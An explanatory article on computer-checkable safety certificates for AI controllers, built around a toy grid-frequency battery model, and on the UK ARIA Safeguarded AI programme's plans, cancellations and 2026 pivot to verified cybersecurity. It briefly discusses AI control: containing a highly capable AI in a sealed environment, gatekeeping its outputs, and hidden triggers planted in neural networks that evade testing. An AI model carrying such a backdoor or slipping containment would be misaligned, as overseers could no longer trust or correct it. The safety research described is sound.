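# Quantitative safety certificates for AI-controlled physical systems, and the UK's ARIA Safeguarded AI programme

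## What a quantitative safety certificate is

A quantitative safety certificate is computer-checkable evidence that a control system keeps the probability of a defined harm below a stated number. The control system might be software that charges and discharges a battery on a power grid or steers a vehicle, and it may contain a neural network whose workings nobody can understand by inspecting it. The stated number always applies to a mathematical model of the physical system. For example, a certificate might support the claim that, if the model of a grid is right, the grid's frequency has at most a one in a million chance of leaving its permitted band during the next minute.

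Aircraft engineers have worked to numerical targets of this kind for decades. In 2024 a UK public funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), began a programme to build such certificates for AI. Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the programme's founding thesis, lists balancing electricity grids first among its possible demonstrations. A battery that steadies a grid is also a convenient example, because a single number describes much of what matters about it.

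### A controller and the system it runs

Britain's alternating current has a nominal frequency of 50 hertz (Hz). The frequency rises when generation exceeds demand and falls when demand exceeds generation, and a bigger mismatch moves it further and faster, as National Grid ESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Policy* (2020) explains. (The National Energy System Operator, NESO, has since replaced National Grid ESO as operator of the British system.) A large battery can counteract these changes by supplying power when the frequency is low and absorbing it when the frequency is high.

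A system's state is a list of numbers describing everything about its present condition that affects what happens next. For a real grid, this list is very long. A trajectory is the sequence of states the system passes through. The controller, or policy, is the rule that turns measurements into actions, which here means turning a frequency reading into an amount of power. Disturbances are changes that come from outside the controller, such as a million kettles switching on or a drop in the wind. The frequency determines what the battery does, and the battery's action changes the frequency, so the two form a closed loop. Safety is a property of the whole loop, because a controller that works well on one grid may cause oscillations on another. A physical process that software senses and acts on in this way is called a cyber-physical system.

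A toy version needs only one number for its state. Let x be the deviation from 50 Hz, measured once a second, and let w be the random disturbance over the next second. Suppose that without the battery the next deviation would simply be x + w, and that the controller removes a fifth of the present deviation each second. The closed loop then follows

x′ = 0.8x + w

where x′ is the deviation one second later. Each second brings a fresh w from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.02 Hz. If the disturbances stopped, a deviation of 0.10 Hz would shrink to 0.08 and then to 0.064. Without the battery the disturbances would accumulate, to a typical 0.15 Hz after a minute. The system starts somewhere within ±0.02 Hz, and a run counts as a failure if the deviation leaves ±0.2 Hz at any point in the next 60 seconds. The task for a certificate is to put a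 provable ceiling on the probability of that failure.

The ±0.2 Hz band matches National Grid ESO's policy, which was to keep the frequency between 49.8 and 50.2 Hz in normal running. The statutory limits are wider, at 49.5 and 50.5 Hz. After the sudden loss of more than 1,000 megawatts (MW) of generation, the policy allowed the frequency to fall to 49.2 Hz, provided it returned to the statutory range within 60 seconds. Leaving the ±0.2 Hz band is therefore a warning sign rather than a disaster. Watt-Logic's *NESO cutting exports during a low frequency event* (2026) reports readings below 49.8 Hz several times on the evening of 23 June 2026.

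Almost everything else about the example is simplified. Real frequency depends on the inertia of heavy spinning machines, real batteries run out of charge, and real controllers act after a delay. The most serious omission is the sudden failure of a power station or cable, which operators worry about most. A Gaussian disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.02 Hz makes a change that large almost impossible.

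NESO calculated that the real grid's frequency would fall below 49.2 Hz once in 7.3 years under its existing rules, and that a further 200 MW of fast response, from sources such as batteries, would cut this to once in 23 years. According to the *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026), in December 2025 the energy regulator, Ofgem, declined to approve NESO's report containing these figures. Keith Bell, the professor Ofgem commissioned to review the method, found the factors behind the analysis mostly reasonable but the evidence too unclear to give others confidence in the level of risk. Ofgem approved the report in May 2026, after NESO had supplied more information on its simulations and assumptions. A risk figure is of little use to anyone who cannot inspect its basis, and a certificate is meant to let people check at least the step from the assumptions to the figure.

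### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of what such a guarantee must contain. It defines an AI system as "guaranteed safe" if the system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides the guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the model. In the battery example, the world model consists of the equation and the distribution of w, and the specification consists of the ±0.2 Hz band, the 60 seconds and the highest tolerable probability of failure.

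Ordinary software verification can often do without a world model. It can still prove facts about a controller's inputs and outputs, for instance that a small change in the frequency reading never causes a large swing in the battery's power. But harm happens on the grid, so a proof about harm has to include a model of the grid.

A world model must also represent its own uncertainty, which comes in two kinds. Bayesian uncertainty can be expressed with probabilities, as with the Gaussian w. Knightian uncertainty can be expressed only as a set of possibilities, with no probabilities assigned to them. If engineers knew only that the standard deviation of w was between 0.01 and 0.03 Hz, they would have no grounds for averaging over that range, and the proof would have to hold for the worst value in it.

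Dalrymple and colleagues add two further conditions. The specification should encode risk criteria that society has set, ideally through collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, include too much rather than too little. The second condition is demanding, and the toy example fails it as a description of the British grid because it leaves out power station trips.

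In their formal version, a policy π maps the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m maps each state and action to a set of probability distributions over what comes next, and the set represents Knightian uncertainty. A specification ψ assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, which a verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range. For the battery, ψ(π, m) could be the worst-case probability of leaving the band within a minute, and the permissible range could be anything up to one in a million.

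None of this depends on how the controller was made or whether anyone can interpret it, which is much of the appeal for neural networks. But the definition is broad in what it allows from a verifier. It includes proofs and sound upper bounds, where "sound" means that the method never accepts a false claim, though it may fail to confirm a true one. It also includes estimates that only converge on the right answer as computing time grows. If the rate of convergence is unknown, such an estimate puts no limit on the error when someone has to make a decision, so "certificate" is a poor name for it.

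Engineers distinguish verification from validation. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses "verification" to mean showing that a system meets its specification, and "validation" to mean ensuring that the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. A safety certificate is a form of verification. ARIA originally called the combination of model, specification and verifier a "gatekeeper" because it controls whether an AI system may act. When the verifier cannot show that the main controller is safe, the system switches to a backup controller that performs less well but has stronger guarantees.

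### The form of the claim

Dalrymple gives the general shape of the statements that ARIA wanted to prove. If a condition A holds of the system at time t₀, then the probability that a condition B holds at time t₁ lies within stated limits. For the battery this becomes:

for every starting deviation within ±0.02 Hz, the probability that the deviation leaves ±0.2 Hz within 60 seconds is at most p.

Condition B here covers the whole minute, not just its last second. The claim fits the general form if the state also includes a flag that switches on at the first exit and stays on. B is then "the flag is on at t₁". For safety, only the upper limit on the probability matters. A lower limit is useful for claims about performance, such as at least a 99% chance that the battery restores the frequency in time.

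The words "for every" mean that the claim must hold at each of the infinitely many starting values between −0.02 and 0.02, including the least favourable, rather than on average over typical ones. Dalrymple contrasts this with the tests that AI companies run on their models before release, which estimate how often a model misbehaves on a finite set of questions. A model that passes those tests could still misbehave on questions outside the set.

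The period matters as much as the probability. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so a battery with a failure risk of exactly one in a million every minute would fail roughly once in two years.

### Hard to find, easy to check

The word "certificate" comes from computer science. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that return a "witness" with each answer. A much simpler program, the checker, can use this evidence to confirm that the particular answer is right.

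Their first example is deciding whether every point in a graph, meaning a set of points joined by lines, can be coloured red or green so that each line joins two different colours. An ordinary program outputs only yes or no, and the user has to trust it. If the answer is yes, a certifying program also outputs the colouring, and the checker goes through the lines once to confirm that each joins two different colours. If the answer is no, the program outputs a ring of points with an odd number of lines. Colours have to alternate around a ring, but on an odd ring the last point would get the same colour as the first, which it is joined to, so no colouring can exist. The user can see that this ring rules out a colouring of this graph without knowing the theorem that every uncolourable graph contains an odd ring.

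A small change to the usual method produces both kinds of witness. The program colours one point red, its neighbours green, their neighbours red, and so on, recording which neighbour each point was coloured from. If a line joins two points of the same colour, the program traces both points back until their paths meet. The two paths and that line form the odd ring.

The extra work is worthwhile because programs can give wrong answers without anyone noticing. LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, included a test for whether a graph can be drawn on a flat surface without any lines crossing. Neumann, Schmidt and Rizkallah report in *How to Trust the Output of Your Program* that the test had an error that was found only after years of intensive use. With a witness and a checker, a wrong answer fails the check the first time it appears.

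Finding a colouring is also easy, so the example understates how much harder it can be to find a proof than to check one. The difference can be enormous for a proof about a neural network in a closed loop. This attracted Dalrymple because a powerful but untrusted AI system can search for the proof, since confidence in the result depends only on the checker. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a formal proof.

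In control problems, the witness is often a certificate function, a function of the system's state whose existence, under stated conditions, proves the safety claim. The main kinds are barrier functions, which separate permitted starting states from forbidden states, and supermartingales, whose expected next value never exceeds their current value. If a search finds no such function, the controller may be unsafe, or the search may have covered the wrong functions.

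### What testing can show

The obvious alternative is to run the system many times and count the failures. For modest targets this works well. Suppose each trial fails independently with probability p. Then n trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and for small p this gives

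p ≈ 3/n.

Three hundred trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1%, and three thousand support one below 0.1%. Showing a rate below one in a million for the battery's 60-second runs takes three million runs without a failure, or nearly six years of operation.

Critical systems often need far lower failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the best-known target, which is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for civil airliners. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the rule above, demonstrating that rate would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. If a failure did occur and engineers fixed it, they would need another long failure-free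 run before they could trust the fix.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same impasse by a Bayesian route. They assume that failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no opinion about that rate. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving a further t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand failure-free hours, the odds of lasting another thousand are therefore even. Strong prior confidence would improve the odds, but it needs a basis other than the test. To have even odds of a million failure-free hours after testing for only a thousand, the observer must more or less believe the system is that reliable before the test begins.

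Dalrymple and colleagues say that after a million safe miles, one can conclude that a self-driving car's failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. By the same reasoning, the probability is only about 63% under Littlewood and Strigini's assumptions.

Even these figures overstate what testing can show, because they hold only if future use resembles the trials. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them. They also cite work showing that someone could plant a trigger in a neural network and make it cryptographically hard to detect. A controller with such a trigger could pass any feasible number of random trials and still fail when an attacker chose.

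A laptop can simulate the toy battery three million times in moments, but simulation doesn't remove the whole difficulty. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, and they deny ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. They argue that the doubt moves to whether the test equipment is itself trustworthy. A simulated grid is also a world model.

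A proof reasons from the model's equations instead of counting successes, so a bound of one in a billion need not take a thousand times the work of one in a million. However, any doubt about the model applies in full to the proof's conclusion. As Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993, a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, not to the product running in the real world.

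## The ARIA programme from 2024 to December 2026

Specialists would need a long time to write the model, specification, controller and proof for a real power grid. ARIA originally planned to have advanced AI do much of this work, while people kept control of the parts that no proof can check. The agency published the plan in February 2024 and launched the programme that April with £59m. By the end of 2025 it had dropped the part of the programme meant to train controllers, and in 2026 it turned from physical systems to cybersecurity.

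### The gatekeeper plan

Dalrymple wanted to adapt frontier models, meaning the most capable general AI models of the day, to three different jobs.

One job was to help engineers write the world model and the specification. An AI assistant could extract physical parameters from spreadsheets and drawings and equations from scientific papers, and fit probabilities to measurements. For the battery, it might estimate the spread of the disturbance w from years of frequency readings, and point out that the model omits power station failures. Engineers would correct the model and work with other people a failure would affect to set the permitted band and the tolerable probability of leaving it.

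Another job was to search for a proof that a given controller meets the specification. A formally verified checker would then accept or reject the proof.

The remaining job was to train the controller. Training usually rewards performance alone, and the resulting network may be safe but too complicated to be proved safe. ARIA wanted a training process that produced networks a verifier could check. If the verifier found a case where the network violated the specification, such as a starting deviation from which the battery overshoots, the process would add that case to the training data. Training and verification would alternate until the verifier proved that the network met the specification.

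The finished system would include the backup controller and software that compares incoming measurements with the world model, because a proof about the battery is of little use once the grid stops behaving as the model assumes.

In its April 2025 call for a machine-learning organisation, ARIA set out how far to trust each AI system. Systems at or below roughly human level would assist with the model and the specification. A far more capable system, which ARIA considered unsafe to deploy directly, would work inside a sealed environment and produce the controllers and their proofs. This division makes sense because a checker can catch a false proof, but only people reading the model can find a danger it leaves out.

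### Three claims to refute

Dalrymple expected sceptics to object at three points, and he gave each of the programme's technical areas (TAs) one objection to refute.

- **TA1, scaffolding**, faced the claim that nobody can write a mathematical definition of safety for a system operating in the real world. Its teams would build a tool with which experts who are not mathematicians could model power grids or epidemics, along with a proof language and a checker.
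- **TA2, machine learning**, faced the claim that training an AI system to meet such a specification provably would not be economically competitive. The answer was to be a learned controller for an important complex system, with verified limits on the probability of harm. It had to beat uncertified controllers on both performance and resilience, though only in simulation.
- **TA3, applications**, faced the claim that nobody would use such systems while mainstream AI was available. To refute it, an organisation would have to keep one running in actual production.

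In Dalrymple's view, success in any one area would have been valuable, and success in all three would have shown a path to safe transformative AI.

### The strategic argument

Dalrymple hoped to change the incentives of AI developers as well as improve the control of power grids. Each developer may have reason to race even if all of them would be better off holding back. He proposed that they agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, until those systems could defend humanity against rogue AI. He thought the agreement could hold if the wait was shorter than 15 years and the guaranteed systems meanwhile earned more than 5% of what unrestricted AI would earn.

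The numbers come from a simple game between two developers. An accident is worth 0 to both of them, and winning the race with unrestricted AI and no accident is worth 1. A developer who holds back for T years earns a fraction α₀ of the unrestricted income during the wait and the full income afterwards. The value of holding back is then

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

where γ = 1/1.0533. This discounts each year's income by 5.33%, the US federal funds rate when Dalrymple was writing. For a ten-year wait and an α₀ of 16.9%, α is about 66%.

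Suppose one developer keeps the agreement and the other considers breaking it. For simplicity, assume that whoever breaks it always wins the race, and that the restricted route carries no risk of an accident. Breaking the agreement is then worth 1 minus the probability of an accident with unrestricted AI. Dalrymple argues that 50% is the "least confident" value for that probability, so keeping the agreement is the better choice if α is above 0.5. With α₀ at 5%, α is above 0.5 for any wait shorter than about 14.4 years, which is close to his limit of 15.

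Even then, a developer whose rival is racing does better to race too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which cooperating is rational only for a player who expects the other to cooperate. Dalrymple imagined that the TA1 software could help by letting developers check each other's certificates. But a certificate for one system can't show that the developer has no other, uncertified system.

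If the wait is between about 14 and 25 years, both developers would gain from an agreement, but each would gain more by breaking it. If the wait is longer than 25 years, they would rather race than agree. Dalrymple assumed that people in 2024 expected a wait of 30 years and an economic return of 3%. He hoped that a successful programme would change these expectations to 13 years and 6%, so a demonstration in a single field would have had to more than halve people's estimate of the wait. He put the actual values at 10 years and 20% (16.9% in his appendix). All these figures are assumptions.

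The result also depends heavily on how dangerous a developer believes its own AI to be. If the developer puts the probability of an accident at 20% instead of 50%, α has to exceed 0.8, and the longest acceptable wait falls from 14.4 years to about four and a half. At 10%, it falls to about two years. The economic return matters much less. If guaranteed systems earned nothing during the wait, the longest acceptable wait at a 50% accident probability would fall only to 13.3 years.

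A profitable certified grid controller might have raised the expected return and shortened the expected wait, but it would have done little to convince a company that its unrestricted AI was likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument therefore works for developers who already think a catastrophe is about as likely as not, and it weakens quickly for those who think it less likely.

### Money and structure

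The £59m was about 7% of ARIA's five-year budget of £800m. The Next Web reported in *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) that some lawmakers had questioned that budget.

ARIA's first call was for theory, and its list of theory projects has 22 entries under the heading TA1.1. Together the teams were to produce one dissertation-length definition of the languages for models, specifications, controllers and proofs. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least seven of the projects as closed by September 2026. Others were still active, including Mirco Giacobbe's work on supermartingale certificates at the University of Birmingham.

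The programme was originally to end with applications, but after feedback on the first version of his thesis, Dalrymple moved the pilot projects to second so that people who knew real systems could shape the tools. ARIA set aside £5.4m for the pilots. In April 2025 there were nine teams, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA planned to narrow the pilots to between two and four application areas in July 2026, and to have deployable products or real pilot deployments by the end of 2027.

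ARIA intended the largest single award, £18m, for one machine-learning organisation that would carry out all of TA2. It first offered up to five teams a total of £1m to write full proposals over three and a half months. It warned from the start that it might choose none of the teams.

ARIA's June 2025 call for the main award required the host organisation to be a UK non-profit with world-class cybersecurity, and at least £3.6m had to come from other funders. For-profit companies and universities could create or partner with such an organisation but could not host the work themselves. ARIA was this strict because a method for making AI reliably meet any specification would also help people whose specifications were harmful. Applications closed on 1 October 2025, and work was to begin early in 2026.

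### The changes of course

ARIA never made the £18m award. Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI capabilities, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought many of the abilities TA2 was meant to develop would soon appear in frontier models anyway.

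The decision was quick. Dalrymple mentioned to ARIA's chief technology officer that the selection would more likely than not end without a winner. The officer asked why they didn't stop it immediately, and the chief executive agreed to stop it.

This reasoning is convincing for some parts of TA2, because a general model that is good at mathematics and programming can help write world models and search for proofs. But TA2 was also supposed to produce a certified controller that outperformed uncertified ones, and somebody still has to build that controller and run the comparison. Without the award, no organisation in the programme had that as its central task.

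ARIA moved the £18m to tooling and widened TA1 from physical control to software, hardware and other fields. It also lost the planned maintainer of the tools, because the machine-learning organisation would have taken over the code in 2027. Under the earlier plan, TA2 would have kept its methods confidential. Dalrymple now hoped that AI companies would use the open-source toolkit to train their next models in formal reasoning.

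ARIA then announced, in a 2026 notice on its programme page, that it would not hold the planned call for the second round of cyber-physical applications. The existing pilots would run to their scheduled end, and a few might receive extensions.

ARIA had wanted the applications to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. In the gatekeeper plan, a grid operator would receive a certified controller but have no access to the AI that designed it. This could protect the world only if developers kept their most dangerous systems contained. ARIA wrote that the pace of progress had falsified its hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

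This is a reason to doubt the strategic value of the applications, because the game described above has only two players, and many more people would have to keep the agreement when powerful AI is openly available. It has no bearing on whether certified control works, and a grid operator needs a trustworthy controller just as much when powerful chatbots are on general sale.

Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme as technical specialist since before it began, then succeeded Dalrymple as programme director. He stayed on as technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis v2.0* (2026), published in May, Ammann wrote that the programme had changed direction because of the speed of AI progress and because timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had "become less likely".

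Ammann's new aim is societal resilience, which means making the systems people depend on harder to attack or break. This doesn't require rival developers to agree on anything, and securing one system is useful even if nobody secures the others. The programme is therefore easier to justify if there is no agreement, but it has given up its original plan for bringing one about.

Ammann also renumbered the technical areas. Since May 2026, TA1 has meant tooling and TA2 has meant applications, so "TA2" in documents from 2025 refers to the cancelled machine-learning work.

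ARIA still lists physical systems as later work. Ammann mentions energy, transport and medical devices, and describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller whose combined behaviour is covered by a certificate. This is essentially the gatekeeper arrangement for the battery. She leaves open whether ARIA will hold another applications call in 2027. The programme is due to finish at the end of that year, so teams chosen through such a call would have months at most, unless ARIA extended the programme.

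### Cybersecurity first

ARIA reversed an earlier decision in 2026 when it made verified software for cybersecurity its first application. In 2024 it had left verified software out of its call for application teams because people already thought it possible. Dalrymple instead cited it as a precedent, comparing his programme to HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA that had built a drone with software proved resistant to hacking.

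ARIA argues for the change on the grounds that verified software has been possible but far too expensive. The main example in its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI: Cybersecurity* (20 May 2026), is seL4, a small operating-system core. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. AI could now do much of that work.

As evidence, ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues with 12,504 formal specifications. Off-the-shelf language models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification. They managed 44% in Verus, a verification tool for the Rust language, and 27% in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs. Newer models should do better. However, the models were given the specifications, while ARIA's teams have to write and justify their own.

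ARIA also argues that proofs could remove the advantage attackers have today, which is that they need only one sufficient chain of flaws while defenders have to protect every entry point. An attack over a network consists entirely of bits sent to a program. If engineers can specify everything the program is allowed to do, and prove that no input makes it do anything else, the attacker has no flaw to exploit.

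The argument excludes phishing and other tricks on people, badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers, and physical leaks such as changes in a chip's power use. ARIA estimates that the attacks covered by the argument account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, and values a robust defence against them at a trillion pounds a year or more. The savings would probably be smaller, because some attackers would switch to the methods that remain.

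Dalrymple had suggested a verified firewall as a first demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for messages that once travelled on dedicated wires. For the toy battery, a verified firewall could stop an intruder from sending false commands. It would not prove that the battery's own controller keeps the frequency within 0.2 Hz of its target.

A typical security proof also differs in form from the battery's certificate. It shows that, under stated assumptions, a program can never enter a forbidden state, and it usually involves no probabilities. ARIA's criteria for success include the completeness of the specification, the realism of the assumed threats, the strength of the proof and the system's performance under attack, but not a numerical limit on the probability of harm. The projects can therefore test AI-assisted specification, proof search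 and checking at a serious scale without having to test the quantitative part of the original idea.

The call offered £20m. ARIA planned to fund between three and six "Blue Teams", at about £2.5m to £3.5m each, to build security-critical software and prove its main security properties. One independent "Red Team", with £2m to £3m, would try to break the software. Blue Teams may keep ownership of their software but must publish their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can inspect them.

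The teams work in eight-week sprints. A Blue Team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, the Red Team attacks it for a week, and the Blue Team spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing its next target. ARIA included the attacks because a correct proof can rest on an incomplete specification or a false assumption about how people will use the software. The Red Team can watch the work throughout, which should help it find such flaws. But it has only one week per sprint to attack several systems, so a system that survives has been tested only briefly.

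By October 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, according to its programme page. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA had planned to fund fewer projects. At the advertised minimum of £2.5m each, eight Blue Teams would use up the £20m, leaving nothing for a Red Team.

The call nevertheless remains open. In November ARIA was still advertising £20m for three to six Blue Teams on its *Funding* page, with applications accepted at any time and reviewed in quarterly batches. The autumn batch closed on 31 October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing. ARIA says on its page for the cybersecurity call that it will announce dates for the next batch soon, but that a review may end without any awards.

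The first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026, and all must finish by the end of November 2027. That leaves time for at most eight sprints, and fewer for teams in later batches.

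## Choosing a system to certify

Some physical systems suit certification much better than others. A battery on a power grid follows well-known physics and has one main quantity to protect, while a car shares the road with people whose behaviour is hard to predict. When ARIA called for application teams in August 2024, it listed seven features that a system suitable for an early demonstration would probably have. Some affect whether anyone could prove a useful bound, and others affect whether the bound would be worth the effort of proving it.

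### The seven criteria

ARIA wanted problems that come in a range of sizes, so that teams could start with a trivial version and add components until it became useful. Without intermediate versions, it is hard to find out why a method that works on a toy problem fails on the real one. For example, a method that divides the range of each state variable into 100 intervals must check 100 cells for the toy battery, which has one variable, but 10 billion for a system with five.

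The science should also be settled. ARIA accepted systems that were difficult because "there's just a lot of moving parts", but not those involving processes that scientists disagree about or cannot measure in enough detail. When a process is poorly understood, engineers have to allow for a wide range of possibilities, some of which may be very bad. If the standard deviation of the battery's disturbances might be as high as 0.1 Hz, the resulting bound would be correct but useless, because the proof would have to allow for a frequency that is typically about 0.17 Hz from its target and almost certainly leaves the ±0.2 Hz band within a minute.

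Even a system with perfectly known equations can be unpredictable if small differences in its starting state grow quickly. In the toy battery, these differences shrink. Two runs that start at opposite ends of the ±0.2 Hz band and have the same disturbances are less than a millionth of a hertz apart after a minute. If the loop multiplied deviations by 1.25 each second instead of 0.8, two runs that started a millionth of a hertz apart would be 0.65 Hz apart after a minute. A proof could then establish very little about the end of that minute, because it has to cover every state consistent with the meter reading. ARIA's list of areas it was exploring nevertheless includes weather prediction, where small errors also grow quickly. A certificate that depended on the weather would have to cover a short period or rely on broad probabilities.

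Certification is expensive, so ARIA also looked for uses where AI was being held back because it was not reliable enough. Few people would pay for a proof about a film recommendation system. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* similarly accepts tests and monitoring as enough for lower-stakes uses, but not for critical infrastructure.

The system had to have a potential value of billions of pounds. Even a correct proof about a system with a small market would have done little to support ARIA's argument that guaranteed systems can compete with ordinary AI.

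Bias can enter a certificate through the world model. Suppose a hospital uses AI to decide which patients to see first, and the hospital's records miss many serious illnesses in one group. A model fitted to those records will underestimate the harm of making that group wait, so the certificate could overstate those patients' safety even if the proof is valid. ARIA asked for data without this kind of bias or a plan to deal with it. It was also concerned that language models might introduce prejudices from internet text.

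The last criterion is that a way of doing the job already exists, even if it is rough or expensive. Engineers can make almost any controller safer by letting it do less, even to the point where it is no longer useful. Comparing a certified controller with the present method shows how much performance engineers gave up to get the guarantee.

None of the seven criteria directly covers whether people can define harm in measurable terms, which seems a serious omission. ARIA did, however, assess the pilot teams on how well they understood their customers' safety requirements. In the ARIA SgAI Notebook, a collection of working notes from the programme, Dei Vilkinsons of the software start-up HASH gives concrete safety requirements as one reason why supply chains suit certification.

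### Grid balancing and driving in mixed traffic

Grid balancing comfortably meets most of the criteria. Driving among human drivers meets the commercial ones just as well, but the scientific ones poorly.

| Criterion | Balancing a grid | Driving in mixed traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Range of sizes | Pass: one battery, then hundreds, then a national grid | Pass: an empty road, then one other car, then a busy junction |
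| Settled science | Mostly: the physics is well understood, and demand is known statistically | Partly: vehicle mechanics is well understood, but people's reactions are not |
| Predictability | Pass in normal running, doubtful once failures cascade | Pass for a second or two, doubtful beyond that |
| Need for trust | Pass | Pass |
| Bias | Low risk in frequency readings, higher in data about customers | Doubtful: data may under-represent some roads and road users |
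| Economic size | Pass | Pass |
| Existing baseline | Pass: present control methods | Pass: human drivers and existing automated systems |

The hardest part of the driving problem is deciding what the world model should allow other people to do. If it allows everything physically possible, an oncoming driver may swerve across the centre line at any moment. On an ordinary two-lane road the gap between passing cars is a metre or two, so no controller could guarantee avoiding a collision. The proof therefore has to assume that drivers won't do certain things, as rules for a safe following distance do, and its guarantee doesn't hold when someone does them.

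Engineers call surroundings such as public roads an open context, because nobody can list in advance every situation that may arise. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) argues that research, standards and regulation separate the AI-related problems of automated driving too strictly from its other problems. The unpredictability of other drivers supports that argument, because it would remain if hand-written code replaced a car's neural network.

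Researchers can still make driving safer without a proof. *CoSafe* (2026) describes a safety layer that monitors several automated vehicles and overrides any it classifies as unsafe. Across seven driving systems on the InterDrive benchmark, it reduced safety violations by an average of 87.8% and raised the driving score by 70%. It did this without making the cars overly cautious. But about one violation in eight remained, and a benchmark average doesn't set an upper limit on the risk in other traffic.

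The grid's good ratings also need some qualification, because the versions of a problem that most need AI are often harder to certify for the same reasons that they need it. Frequency control with one battery is easy to certify partly because a simple rule can do the job, so there is little need for AI. The case for AI is stronger for coordinating millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries, which is too complex for traditional centralised control. But the model then has to include when people charge their cars and heat their homes, and the baseline is weaker because the traditional method doesn't extend to so many devices.

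### The pilot projects

None of the nine pilots ARIA funded appears to have published a certified controller, and there is no public sign of one in operational use. ARIA did not expect certificates at this stage. It asked the pilot teams to draft models and specifications by hand, arrange them from simple to complex, find data, and design ways to evaluate controllers. The whole programme would then use these problems as benchmarks.

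The cancelled second round would have provided a little over £8m to turn this work into products. ARIA's most ambitious aim was for an operator to be using one in practice by 2028. Without that round, the public record is mostly of preparatory work.

#### Energy

SAGEflex, led by Thomas Morstyn at Oxford, studies how to coordinate millions of small devices. Small changes in how people use these devices could free up as much energy as several big power plants, according to the University of Oxford. The team works on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many controllers learn by trial and error to act together. Grid operators and the companies that pool customers' devices have not adopted the method because it lacks safety guarantees. SAGEflex set out to write rigorous safety specifications, test problems, and software for training and comparing controllers.

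PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, the project's page at Morstyn's laboratory, lists GradMAP, a 2026 method by Zhou and colleagues. GradMAP coordinates large numbers of devices while accounting for uncertainty and the network's limits. This is relevant progress, but training a controller to respect a limit does not prove that it always will, or that it will with a stated probability.

The laboratory also says it has shown that AI data centres could help steady the grid's frequency. Oxford University Innovation, the university's commercialisation company, advertises what seems to be the same idea. Its software rapidly varies the power limits of a data centre's processors. The company claims a 0.7% increase in processor lifetime, a 0.3% increase in computation per watt and almost no delay to computing. These performance figures do not bound the probability of a failure.

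#### Pharmaceutical supply chains

The supply-chain pilot, SAILS, has published the most detailed account of what its models and safety rules might contain. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* draws on more than 100 interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies, and describes six possible uses of certified AI. HASH also worked with Oxford and other teams to build mathematical models of supply-chain processes.

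One use is transporting medicines that must stay cold, often between 2 and 8°C. If a shipment is getting too warm, the controller could choose another route or pause the journey until the temperature is stable. The world model would include conditions along each route, how fast the product degrades and whether replacements are available. The safety rules include never recommending an action that increases the risk of a temperature breach, never allowing delivery of a product that has failed or needs assessment, and always detecting a breach correctly.

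These rules are a useful start, but nobody could yet prove that a system meets them. Thermometers fail, so no real system can "always" detect a breach. A rule against increasing the risk must also define the alternative used for comparison, because doing nothing may be the riskiest choice if the refrigeration has broken down. Vilkinsons's later post in the ARIA SgAI Notebook comes closer to a quantitative claim by allowing violations up to a probability ε, but it does not propose a value for ε.

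HASH models shipments with a type of Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places when events occur. A token can represent a batch of medicine and record its temperature exposure and remaining shelf life as it moves from supplier to vehicle to warehouse. Petrinaut, HASH's open-source software for building these models, is one of the pilot's more tangible products. ARIA SgAI Notebook's *SDCPNs* (2026) uses the same modelling language to describe an industrial gas supplier, a fleet of trucks and a semiconductor factory.

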